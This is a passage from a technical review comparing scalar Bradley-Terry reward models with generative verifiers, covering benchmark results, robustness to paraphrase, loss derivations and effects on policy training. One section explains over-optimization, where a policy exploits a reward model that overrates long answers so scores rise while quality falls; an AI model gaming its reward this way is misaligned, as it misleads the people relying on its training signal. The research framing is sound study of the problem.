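The table shows pairwise accuracy in the four domains, then how often a model picks the best of four answers, all in per cent. The last column gives the results of a paraphrase test, which a model passes if it ranks the four answers in the same order for three wordings of the same prompt. A dash marks a missing value.

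| Model | How it scores | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Best of four | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Probability of Yes | 71.3 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 71.4 | 44.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Probability of Yes | 70.9 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four answers | 72.2 | 65.6 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
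| Qwen3-235B | Grade from 1 to 10 | 63.6 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 | 34.6 | 40.0 |

The best scalar and generative models are practically tied overall but differ by domain. Most generative models score lowest in writing, and most scalar models score lowest in reasoning. Models that give grades do especially badly in writing, but a tie between two grades counts as an error, so their scores understate what they can distinguish. The other nine generative set-ups average 58.4% in writing, 4 points below the eight scalar models' 62.4%. The two kinds are about equal in reasoning, where the generative set-ups average 61.4% and the scalar models 61.0%.

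Zhou and Li suggest that generative models struggle with writing because the answers are long, averaging about 1,450 tokens, compared with about 510 in reasoning. The reasoning results also measure a different skill from those in earlier sections, because Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code answers for correctness. The task is therefore to match a style rather than find an error, which removes the main advantage of reasoning verifiers.

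*RMGAP* tests Qwen3-8B both as a prompted generative model and as the base of a scalar reward model. The scalar model, trained on 26 million preference pairs, averaged 70.0% pairwise accuracy, only 2.8 points higher than the prompted model got by answering Yes or No. The preference pairs probably taught the scalar model mostly about general quality, which doesn't help much when the right answer depends on the user. None of the generative models had preference training for judging responses, so *RMGAP* can't show how well a trained verifier would adapt.

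### Reworded prompts and answers

The paraphrase test favours scalar models. Skywork-Reward-V2 keeps the answers in the same order in 58% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also scores one answer at a time, does so in 35%. Their different base models may explain some of this gap. Qwen3-235B's 16% is less informative because Zhou and Li shuffle the four answers before the model ranks them, so a change in the ranking may be due to the order of the answers rather than the wording of the prompt. Consistency also has little value by itself, since a model that ignored the prompt would pass every time.

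*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes ten kinds of change to prompts and answers from RM-Bench that should not affect which answer is better. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or a random web link, and five alter the answers, for example by translating them or adding Markdown formatting. The paper measures how much a model's confidence in the better answer drops, and divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. An average drop of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an effect size of 0.5. The paper then randomly flips the signs of the drops many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a large effect.

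They tested 26 models, of which 21 are scalar, three generative and two policies trained with DPO. The table shows results on chat prompts for seven of the changes. A negative effect means confidence rose.

| Change | Scalar models with a significant loss (of 21) | Average effect, scalar | Generative models with a significant loss (of 3) | Average effect, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in the prompt | 11 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.09 |
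| Random username in the prompt | 11 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Random web link in the prompt | 12 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Longer answers | 2 | −0.02 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Markdown formatting in the answers | 6 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Synonyms in the answers | 17 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Translated answers | 18 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.20 |

The generative models lose less than the scalar models from synonyms, translation and changes to the prompt, but more from extra length and formatting. These averages are uncertain because there are only three generative models. Size may also explain part of the difference, since two of the three have at least 70 billion parameters. The three scalar models with no significant loss from any change are also large, with 27 or 34 billion parameters.

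Qwen3-8B again allows a comparison of both kinds on the same base model. The effect of synonyms is 0.35 for the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 model and 0.11 for the prompted generative model, and the effect of translation is 0.44 and 0.14, respectively. Longer answers raise the scalar model's confidence (an effect of −0.20) and lower the generative model's (0.21). The averages show the same pattern, so model size doesn't explain all of the difference.

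However, the prompt for the generative models includes an instruction to ignore style, formatting, language and length, which the scalar models don't get. This gives the generative models an advantage in the test, although a developer could use the same instruction in practice. Their losses from length and formatting are more striking because they occur despite the instruction. The effect sizes may also not be fully comparable, because a generative model writes a short explanation before its verdict, and variation between explanations could increase the standard deviation and make the effect look smaller.

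Both kinds of model may be more reliable on tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. Zang and colleagues found that, across all 26 models, the same changes did much less damage in mathematics and code than in chat and safety.

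## Why might one kind transfer better, and can scalar models be trained to do the same?

A direct verifier and a Bradley-Terry model minimize almost the same loss, so the loss function probably doesn't explain the difference in transfer. They differ in their output layers and in what they read before scoring, and a reasoning verifier also writes an assessment first. Scalar models can close some of the gap in transfer if they keep learning to generate text while they learn to score. With one base model, this closed more than half of the gap to a direct verifier on RewardBench, but with another it widened the gap.

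### A choice between two letters is a Bradley-Terry probability

A language model computes a raw output, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. For just the letters A and B, with logits *z*_A and *z*_B, this gives

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

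This is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits in place of the two scores. Logits of 3.2 and 2.4 give A a probability of 0.69, just as scores of 1.2 and 0.4 did in the earlier example.

In ordinary training the softmax covers the whole vocabulary, which adds a term to the loss. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the probabilities of the two letters and A is the right one, then

$$-\log p_A = -\log\frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} - \log(p_A + p_B)$$

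The term with the fraction is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other term does not depend on which answer is better, and it falls to zero as the model shifts all its probability to A and B.

The label-smoothed loss that Wang and colleagues use for GRAM follows from the same formula. Let *d* be the logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one, and let σ(*d*) stand for 1 / (1 + *e*^−*d*). With a smoothing value ε, the model should give the right letter a probability of 1 − ε and the wrong one ε, so the loss is

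$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

Because σ(−*d*) equals *e*^−*d* times σ(*d*), its logarithm is log σ(*d*) − *d*. Substituting this gives

$$-\log\sigma(d) + \epsilon d$$

which is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to the difference. The slope of this loss is σ(*d*) − 1 + ε, so the minimum is where σ(*d*) = 1 − ε, or

$$d = \ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

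With ε = 0.1, this is ln 9, the 2.2 given earlier. The loss there is 0.33. Increasing the difference to 5 would raise the loss to 0.51, although the plain Bradley-Terry loss would keep falling, from 0.11 to 0.01.

With their 3-billion-parameter base model, Wang and colleagues found that smoothing between the two letters raised a direct verifier's RewardBench accuracy from 78.8% to 80.2%. Conventional smoothing, which presumably spreads the spare probability over the whole vocabulary, raised it only to 79.0%. The full GRAM model, which is also trained on unlabelled pairs, improved from 82.1% to 83.6% with two-letter smoothing.

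The derivation doesn't require the scores to be logits, so a developer can add the same penalty to a scalar model by using the difference between its two scores as *d*.

### Is the Bradley-Terry loss sound for reward models?

The Bradley-Terry model was designed for players who meet many times, but most answers in preference data appear in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public ranking of chatbots, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. Estimating a separate strength for each of *N* players from random pairings takes at least on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons. Preference data typically has *N*/2 comparisons for *N* answers, so a reward model has to predict an answer's score from its features.

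Sun and colleagues first explain that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes every answer has a fixed true value, and that an annotator comparing two answers adds a personal bias to each value before choosing the answer with the higher total. The formula is exact if the difference between the annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution instead gives the Thurstone model, an older model of paired comparisons.

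They then prove that the predicted preference probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of labels *n* grows. The proof covers a small neural network that reads a fixed embedding of the prompt and answer, a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1. The true score has to be a function of this embedding, and the true preference probabilities have to meet smoothness and regularity conditions, which the constant *s* below combines. Training must also come close to the lowest possible loss. For a large enough *n*, the error then satisfies

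$$\text{error} \leq C\,\log^2(n)\; n^{-s/(s+d)}$$

where *C* depends on the network's depth and other constants. The error is the average logarithm of the ratio between true and predicted probabilities, with a cap that stops a few extreme cases from dominating.

The guarantee is very weak for embeddings as large as those of language models. With *s* = 4 and an embedding of four numbers, ten times as many labels would cut the last factor to about a third. With 4,096 numbers, a typical size for an 8-billion-parameter model, the same increase would cut it by only 0.2%, and the logarithm's growth would more than cancel this for any realistic dataset. Real models may learn much faster than the upper bound implies, but a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many labels to collect.

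The theorem doesn't explain the transfer gap either, because it concerns new pairs from the same source as the training data, and fine-tuning a whole language model changes the embedding that the proof holds fixed. It does show that sparse comparisons are not in themselves a flaw in the Bradley-Terry approach. Sun and colleagues also argue that the Bradley-Terry loss isn't necessary, because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly to identify the best one. They propose an ordinary binary classifier as an alternative.

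### What still differs once the losses match

A logit is the product of the model's last hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarizes the text so far, and one row of the output layer. If *u*_A and *u*_B are the rows for the two letters and *h* is the hidden state, the difference that a direct verifier learns is

$$d = (u_A - u_B) \cdot h(\text{instruction, prompt, answer 1, answer 2})$$

A Bradley-Terry model with a linear head *u* learns

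$$d = u \cdot h(\text{prompt, answer 1}) - u \cdot h(\text{prompt, answer 2})$$

The direct verifier therefore also has a scalar head, which is the difference between two rows of its unembedding matrix. This head comes from pretraining, whereas the Bradley-Terry model's head starts from random numbers. The verifier also receives both answers together, with an instruction describing the task.

The Bradley-Terry model guarantees that swapping two answers changes only the sign of their score difference, and that its preferences can't form a cycle. If answer 1 scores 0.8 higher than answer 2, and answer 2 scores 0.5 higher than answer 3, then answer 1 must score 1.3 higher than answer 3. A pairwise verifier has to learn this consistency from data, which is why developers often run it with the answers in both orders.

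A generative verifier is discriminative in the classical statistical sense, as is a Bradley-Terry model, because it takes the answers as input and learns the probability of a verdict. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of a class directly, whereas a generative classifier learns how each class produces its data, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the class of a new item. In classical theory, a generative classifier can approach its best accuracy with fewer labels, although a discriminative one may do better with more. Since both kinds of reward model are discriminative, this difference doesn't explain any advantage of generative verifiers over Bradley-Terry models.

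### Hidden states and surface tokens

A theoretical analysis of training gives little reason to expect a verdict token to transfer better than a scalar head. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how one training step on one preference pair changes the score of an unrelated answer. They assume that the hidden states stay fixed and only the output layer learns. If *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the hidden states for the chosen and rejected answers and *h* is the one for the new answer, a scalar model's score changes by

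$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\; h \cdot (h^+ - h^-)$$

where η is the learning rate and *g* is the probability the model had given to the wrong choice. Suppose the chosen answer has the hidden state (1, 0), the rejected one (0, 1) and the new one (0.9, 0.2). The product is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the new answer's score rises. What the model learns from the pair carries over to answers with similar hidden states, even if they share no words with the training answers.

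Razin and colleagues derive a similar result for a direct verifier that judges one answer with Yes or No. Its score also changes mainly according to the similarity between hidden states, although the weights in the formula are more complicated.

Their main subject is a third type, the implicit reward model, which is a policy used as its own judge. Its score is

$$r = \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

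where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the frozen copy and β is a constant. This is the score behind DPO, and Razin and colleagues train it with the Bradley-Terry loss too. Here a training step depends on which exact tokens the answers share. Raising the score of one answer can lower the score of a paraphrase, because probability moves towards the chosen wording and away from the alternatives.

They showed this with 80 training statements, each paired with a reply that agreed with it and one that disagreed. The chosen replies included "A truthful reply is yes" and the rejected ones "My judgement: no". On paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the scalar model and the Yes/No verifier got every pair right, while the implicit model got about 2% right.

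Generative verifiers don't have this weakness, even though they and implicit models both use a language model's output probabilities. An implicit model's score is the probability of writing the answer, token by token, relative to the frozen copy. A verifier takes the answer as input, and its score is the probability of then outputting the token Yes. Rewording the answer therefore changes the tokens that the implicit model scores, but not the token that the verifier scores.

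Razin and colleagues also tested all three types on more realistic data. They started from six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test | Bradley-Terry model | Yes/No verifier | Implicit model |
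|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

The implicit model does worse when only the wording changes, but after training on chat it scores 10 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on mathematics and code. Most of that lead comes from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the implicit model scores 73.7% and the Bradley-Terry model 51.3%. On RewardMATH both models score about 59%, so the lead may reflect something particular to RewardBench's pairs rather than greater skill at mathematics. Even so, the result shows that implicit models do not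 always transfer worse.

Razin and colleagues found evidence against another explanation for the implicit models' weakness, which is that they have to learn to write good answers, and this can be harder than recognizing them. The test was a puzzle that asks for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the implicit model distinguished valid from invalid routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the scalar model, yet it couldn't write a single valid route. At least for this puzzle, then, it learned to judge answers without learning to write them.

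### Reading one answer or both

The same table has another controlled comparison of scalar models and direct verifiers. After training on chat, the two transfer equally well. After training on mathematics, the Yes/No verifier is 5.8 points ahead on chat and code but 7 points behind on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Its lead on chat and code is hard to interpret because the scalar model does no better than guessing there, and four of the five tests use versions of the same 200 chat examples.

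The direct verifiers that clearly outscored Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench read both answers before choosing a letter. Razin and colleagues' verifier and Zhang and colleagues' verifier each read one answer at a time, and the latter barely beat its scalar baseline.

| Model | Answers read at once | Output layer at the start | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | One | New | The baseline |
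| PairRM | Both | New | Worse than the A/B verifier on RewardBench |
| Yes/No verifier | One | Pretrained | No consistent lead over scalar models |
| A/B verifier | Both | Pretrained | About 4 to 6 points above Bradley-Terry on RewardBench |

Reading both answers together could help because the model can look for where they differ, such as a single wrong line of code. But neither joint reading nor a pretrained output layer seems to be enough alone. The combination may matter, perhaps because the base model can already answer questions like "which of these is better?".

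The evidence for this is indirect because the results come from different experiments. Razin and colleagues used at most 2,000 training pairs, while Wang and colleagues used up to 400,000. Training all four models on the same pairs would settle the question. A developer could also give a scalar model the Yes/No verifier's instruction and set its new head to the difference between the base model's output weights for Yes and No. The scalar model would then start with whatever judgement the base model can express in one word, and any remaining gap would have to come from training.

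### Overfitting or lost ability?

Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the pairwise ranking loss gives such a strong training signal that a capable language model overfits to it. A generative verifier has a harder task, with two answers and an instruction in every input, and they argue that this variety encourages more general learning.

However, their own derivation has the verifier minimizing the same ranking loss. That leaves the harder input as their remaining explanation, and they don't isolate its effect with an experiment. Overfitting could explain why the Bradley-Terry models score well on held-out data and less well on RewardBench, but so could the loss of some of their earlier abilities.

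Fine-tuning can destroy such abilities when the output layer is new. That layer starts with random weights, and the training signal passes through it to reach the rest of the network, so the pretrained layers at first change in partly arbitrary directions. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) starts from earlier theoretical work showing that this can distort pretrained features and reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data.

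Freezing the pretrained layers and training only the head prevents distortion, but it doesn't solve the transfer problem. In Yang and colleagues' tests with Gemma-2B, the frozen model scored 66.4% on HHH-Alignment after training on 400,000 pairs, compared with 73.4% for the fully trained one. In the GRAM experiments, freezing still left the larger scalar model 5 points behind the direct verifier on RewardBench. A scalar model therefore needs to adapt its pretrained features as well as preserve them.

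### Keeping the language head during training

Yang and colleagues' solution is to keep the original language head next to the new scalar one and train both on the same hidden states. This is the regularized Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline for GRAM. The total loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where *L*_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss and α sets the weight of the text loss. The most reliable version of the text loss is

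$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(\text{chosen answer} \mid \text{prompt})\big)$$

This loss falls as the language head gives the chosen answer a higher probability. When the answer is long, its exact sequence is very improbable, and the loss is close to β times the ordinary imitation loss. The hidden states have to stay useful for writing text, so training the scalar head can't change them freely.

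Yang and colleagues motivate the method with an adversarial problem in which a reward model must fit the preference labels while a policy searches for answers that the reward model overrates. Under some assumptions, this problem reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss plus two text losses, one for imitating chosen answers and one with the form of DPO. They then give the policy and the reward model separate heads, which loosens the mathematical link between them, so the derivation suggests the method but doesn't prove that it works.

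They trained models on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without the text loss. MT-Bench here is a set of human preferences between answers to difficult chat questions.

| Test and base model | Plain, 40,000 pairs | Text loss, 40,000 pairs | Plain, 400,000 pairs | Text loss, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs, Gemma-2B | 68.8 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
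| HHH-Alignment, Gemma-2B | 70.3 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma-2B | 69.1 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 64.5 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 70.8 |
| RewardBench, Mistral-7B | 68.2 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 77.6 |

The text loss helps in every comparison, usually more on unfamiliar data than on held-out pairs. On three of the four out-of-distribution rows, the scalar model with the text loss did better after 40,000 pairs than the plain model did after 400,000, though it reads no critiques and needs no extra data. The label-equivalence ratio at those levels of accuracy is therefore probably above 10. On held-out pairs the ratio is below 10, because the plain model did better after 400,000 pairs than the model with the text loss did after 40,000.

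The 10-point gain for Mistral-7B at 40,000 pairs is less certain than it looks. More than half of it comes from RewardBench's Reasoning part, where the plain model scored 57.9%. Label smoothing alone raised that score to 79.7%, while adding a margin to the loss, another common adjustment, lowered it to 43.6%. A score that changes this much with the loss may also vary between training runs.

Yang and colleagues' other baselines allow a rough test of the overfitting explanation. The text loss gains an average of 4.7 points across the table's eight out-of-distribution comparisons. Label smoothing, which directly limits overconfidence, gains 0.4, and the margin gains 0.1. An ensemble of three scalar models gains 1.8. Keeping the hidden states useful for text therefore seems to matter more than limiting the model's confidence.

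A smaller result supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues found that a linear scalar head did better than a larger nonlinear one in three of the four RewardBench comparisons with the text loss. The linear head has fewer randomly initialized parameters, so it should disturb the pretrained layers less. With this head, Gemma-2B also scored higher on RewardBench after 40,000 pairs (69.5%) than the plain model did after 400,000.

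The text loss helps preserve the base model's abilities, but it also trains the model to write the chosen answers. This makes additional use of the preference labels and teaches the model what good answers in this data look like. Applying the loss to unrelated text would separate these effects, because any gain that remained would have to come from preserving the base model's abilities.

### How much of the gap does the text loss close?

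Yang and colleagues didn't train a generative verifier, so their gains can't be compared with a verifier's lead over a scalar model. The GRAM experiments by Wang and colleagues allow that comparison. The next table shows the direct verifier's lead, in points, before and after Wang and colleagues added the text loss to the scalar model.

| Base model | Test | Lead over plain Bradley-Terry | Lead over Bradley-Terry with text loss | Share of gap closed |
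|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | RewardBench | 5.9 | 2.6 | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | HHH-Alignment | 4.3 | 0.6 | 86% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | RewardBench | 6.0 | 7.6 | None |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | HHH-Alignment | 1.1 | 4.8 | None |

Size alone doesn't explain the failure on the smaller base model, since Gemma-2B is even smaller and improved on every test. The weight of the text loss, α, may have been wrong for the model that failed. If α is too large, the model learns too little about preferences, and if it is too small, the text loss has little effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method's success depends on the model.

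The results with the larger base model suggest that lost ability accounts for a good part of the gap, but they don't show that scalar models would catch up if both kinds had the same advantage. Text training helps verifiers too, as Zhang and colleagues found when they removed the solution-writing term from their verifier's loss. GRAM's first stage is also a form of text training, and on RewardBench, at 8 billion parameters, GRAM still scores 7.7 points higher than the scalar model trained with the text loss. Some of that lead comes from label smoothing and from learning to write two different answers, so not all of it can be attributed to the verdict token.

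With more labels and full fine-tuning, the text loss still helps, but less. Yang and colleagues used the text loss to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one of the largest public preference datasets, and compared it with an earlier Bradley-Terry model that used the same base model and data. Their model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, up from 84.7% for the earlier model, with the largest gain on Reasoning, from 86.4% to 92.3%. This fits the idea that plain scalar models slowly relearn from labels what they lost when the new head was added.

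### Written reasoning with a Bradley-Terry likelihood

Written reasoning is the easiest of the differences to add to a scalar model, and Ankner and colleagues did so with their critique-writing models. But it doesn't guarantee transfer, since Mahan and colleagues' rationalizer variant scored poorly on RewardBench.

Ankner and colleagues train the writing by imitation, so the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't directly reward critiques that lead to better scores. Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization instead trains written reasoning with a Bradley-Terry likelihood. For a model that assesses each answer before scoring it, the score depends on which assessment it happens to write, so the likelihood has to be an average over possible assessments:

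$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \text{average of } \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this average. Suppose the model writes four pairs of assessments, whose scores give the chosen answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Averaging the four separate losses instead would give 0.99, and the worst pair would account for more than half of that total.

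The gradient of the loss weights each pair of assessments in proportion to the resulting probability of the chosen answer, so the four pairs get weights of 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%. Training changes the model's writing by making the assessments with the largest weights more likely. With the Bradley-Terry likelihood, assessments that clearly separate the two answers therefore get more weight than those that barely put them in the right order. If the reward depended only on the verdict, as in the simplest use of GRPO, the pairs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 would count equally because both rank the right answer higher.

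## Does better transfer on test sets carry over to training a policy?

Better transfer on test sets carries over only partly to policy training. With the same preference labels, training against a generative verifier usually produces a slightly better policy than training against a Bradley-Terry model, but this advantage is much smaller than the verifier's advantage in ranking answers. Basing rewards on rankings instead of probabilities recovers more of that advantage. Written reasoning helps less reliably here than on RewardBench, because training against reasoning verifiers sometimes produces worse policies than training against less accurate direct ones.

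### Answers that change during training

Unlike the answers in a fixed test set, a policy's answers change after every update. At first they may resemble the answers the reward model was trained on, which were written by people or other language models. But each update makes highly scored answers more likely, including any that the reward model overrates. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, the policy will write longer ones, which may soon exceed the length of any in the reward model's training data. The scores can then keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

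Best-of-N selection causes milder over-optimization because it only picks among answers from an unchanged policy. To detect over-optimization, researchers need a second evaluator that is not used in training. This oracle or gold evaluator is usually another reward model.

Wang and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy with their reward model, GRAM, and with baseline reward models. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. The oracle's scores and the reward model's own scores both rose with GRAM, but with the baselines the oracle's scores began to fall early in training while the reward models' own scores rose.

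The next table compares the resulting policies. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to one from a fixed baseline system. The first two columns give the reward models' accuracy, also in per cent.

| Reward model (8B) | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | Policy's win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 4.6 | 3.1 |
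| Bradley-Terry with text loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Direct verifier | 66.8 | 80.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Direct verifier with freezing | 65.4 | 82.6 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Direct verifier with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 12.6 | 11.1 |

Ranking the reward models by RewardBench accuracy gives the same order as ranking the policies trained with them, except that freezing and label smoothing are swapped. Accuracy on held-out pairs predicts policy quality poorly, since the model with the highest accuracy on them trained the weakest policy. This is the best evidence that out-of-distribution accuracy matters for policy training, but it comes from one experiment with five reward models.

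The scalar model's policy is only 1.4 points behind the plain direct verifier's, a gap that could be due to chance. GRAM's 7.3-point lead over the scalar model is much clearer, but it includes the benefits of unlabelled pairs and label smoothing. The comparison also lacks a win rate for a plain Bradley-Terry model.

The verifiers may also have benefited from the form of their reward, which is the probability that a new answer beats a reference answer from the same policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that this makes PPO more stable. A scalar model could provide a similar reward if the developer subtracted the reference answer's score from the new answer's.

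### Accurate rankings, weak scores

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), including much of the same group, later examined why generative models help so little in reinforcement learning. They trained both kinds of model on the 40,500 preference pairs of HelpSteer3. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama base, the generative model ranked answers much more accurately on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, though they plot these results without listing the values. Training a policy on its scores with GRPO raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.5% to only 31.4%.

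Their method, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), uses the verifier only to compare answers. GRPO samples a group of *m* answers to each prompt, and the verifier judges every pair. The reward for answer *i* is

$$r_i = \alpha \times (\text{number of other answers that it beats})$$

where α is a constant, set to 0.1. Eight answers require 28 comparisons. If the verdicts form a cycle, a program accepts those with the widest vote margins first and discards any that contradict the order so far.

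The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates as percentages. Some policies write out their reasoning before the answer, but the reward models receive only the answer.

| Policy | Reward models | Policy reasons first | Scalar score | Verifier's probability | Verifier's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3B | Yes | 30.5 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3B | No | 27.6 | 28.4 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | Yes | 33.2 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
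| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | No | 30.1 | 32.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3B | Yes | 27.8 | 30.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3B | No | 26.8 | 28.1 | 34.8 |

The verifier's probabilities beat the scalar scores in all six settings, by 1.8 points on average. With rankings, the average lead over scalar scores was 5.8 points. The probabilities gave no consistent gain on other tests. With 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before answering, the probabilities did worse than scalar scores on WildBench (a set of real user requests), general knowledge and mathematics. Rankings beat both on all three.

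Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to verifier probabilities that are nearly all close to zero or one. Once a verifier has written an assessment favouring an answer, its verdict is almost certain. In a related verifier that judges one answer at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If five of eight answers have rewards near 1 and three have rewards near 0, the five good answers end up at 0.77 and the others at −1.29, so the policy can't learn which of the five is best. A full ranking of the eight spreads the values from 1.53 to −1.53 in steps of 0.44.

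Those steps are always equal, however, even if the best answer is far better than the second and the rest are nearly identical. A complete ranking of the group therefore can't reflect the size of quality differences, although Wang and colleagues argue that rankings do. Their second version reflects these differences to some extent. It compares each answer with a fixed set of reference answers, called anchors, so two answers that beat the same anchors get the same reward. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate was 41.3% using anchors and a majority vote of eight assessments, compared with 35.8% using probabilities.

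Additional computation doesn't explain the whole gain. When Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many verifier calls as RRC, its win rate with the 3-billion-parameter model reached at most 32.8%, 3.6 points below RRC's.

The experiments lack a more important control that rewards each answer for its rank among the eight under the scalar model, instead of its raw score. This would take almost no extra work, since the scalar scores already put the answers in order. Without this control, the 5.8-point lead could reflect the change of reward model, the switch from raw scores to ranks, or both. The generative model also learned from the annotators' written reasons, which the scalar model didn't receive.

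### A less accurate model can train a better policy

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, also trained both kinds of reward model on the same data, about 43,000 prompts with two to eight ranked answers each. All their reward models start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The generative model writes an assessment of each answer and grades it from 0 to 10.

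On held-out data, the scalar model's rankings were closer to the correct order than the generative model's, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.673 compared with 0.588. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so these values correspond to about 84% and 79% of pairs in the right order.

The paper's method, LatentRM, combines a generator that writes an assessment with a scalar head that reads it and scores each answer. The generator's reward is the log-likelihood the scalar head gives to the correct ranking, so the generator learns to write assessments that help the head rank answers correctly. LatentRM reached a τ of 0.712.

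Lee and colleagues then trained a policy against each reward model. LatentRM's policy won 58.5% of comparisons against the scalar model's policy and 51.5% against the generative model's. If win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the generative model's policy would beat the scalar model's about 57% of the time. The scalar model's policy also showed over-optimization. As in the GRAM experiments, the scalar model had the advantage on familiar data and lost it when the policy's answers changed.

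A small industrial test had a similar result. *SHE* (2025) used both kinds of reward model in reinforcement learning to train a model that judges the relevance of e-commerce search results. The trained model's macro F1, which averages F1 over the classes, was 77.0 without a reward model, 77.3 with a scalar one and 77.7 with a generative one. With 13,000 test items, the 0.4-point difference between the scalar and generative reward models may be due to chance.

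### Direct and reasoning verifiers as trainers

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared direct and reasoning verifiers for training policies to write short stories. They first trained a direct verifier with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs from LitBench, where each pair contains two Reddit stories on the same prompt and the one with more votes is treated as better. This verifier agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label the training data for smaller verifiers and to evaluate the policies.

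The smaller verifiers have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policies 0.6 to 8 billion, all based on Qwen3. The direct verifiers were trained with SFT, the reasoning verifiers with GRPO, and the policies with online DPO. Online DPO repeatedly samples two new answers from the current policy and has the verifier pick the better one, whereas ordinary DPO reuses a fixed set of answer pairs. Because online DPO needs only comparisons, saturated probabilities can't explain a difference between the verifiers.

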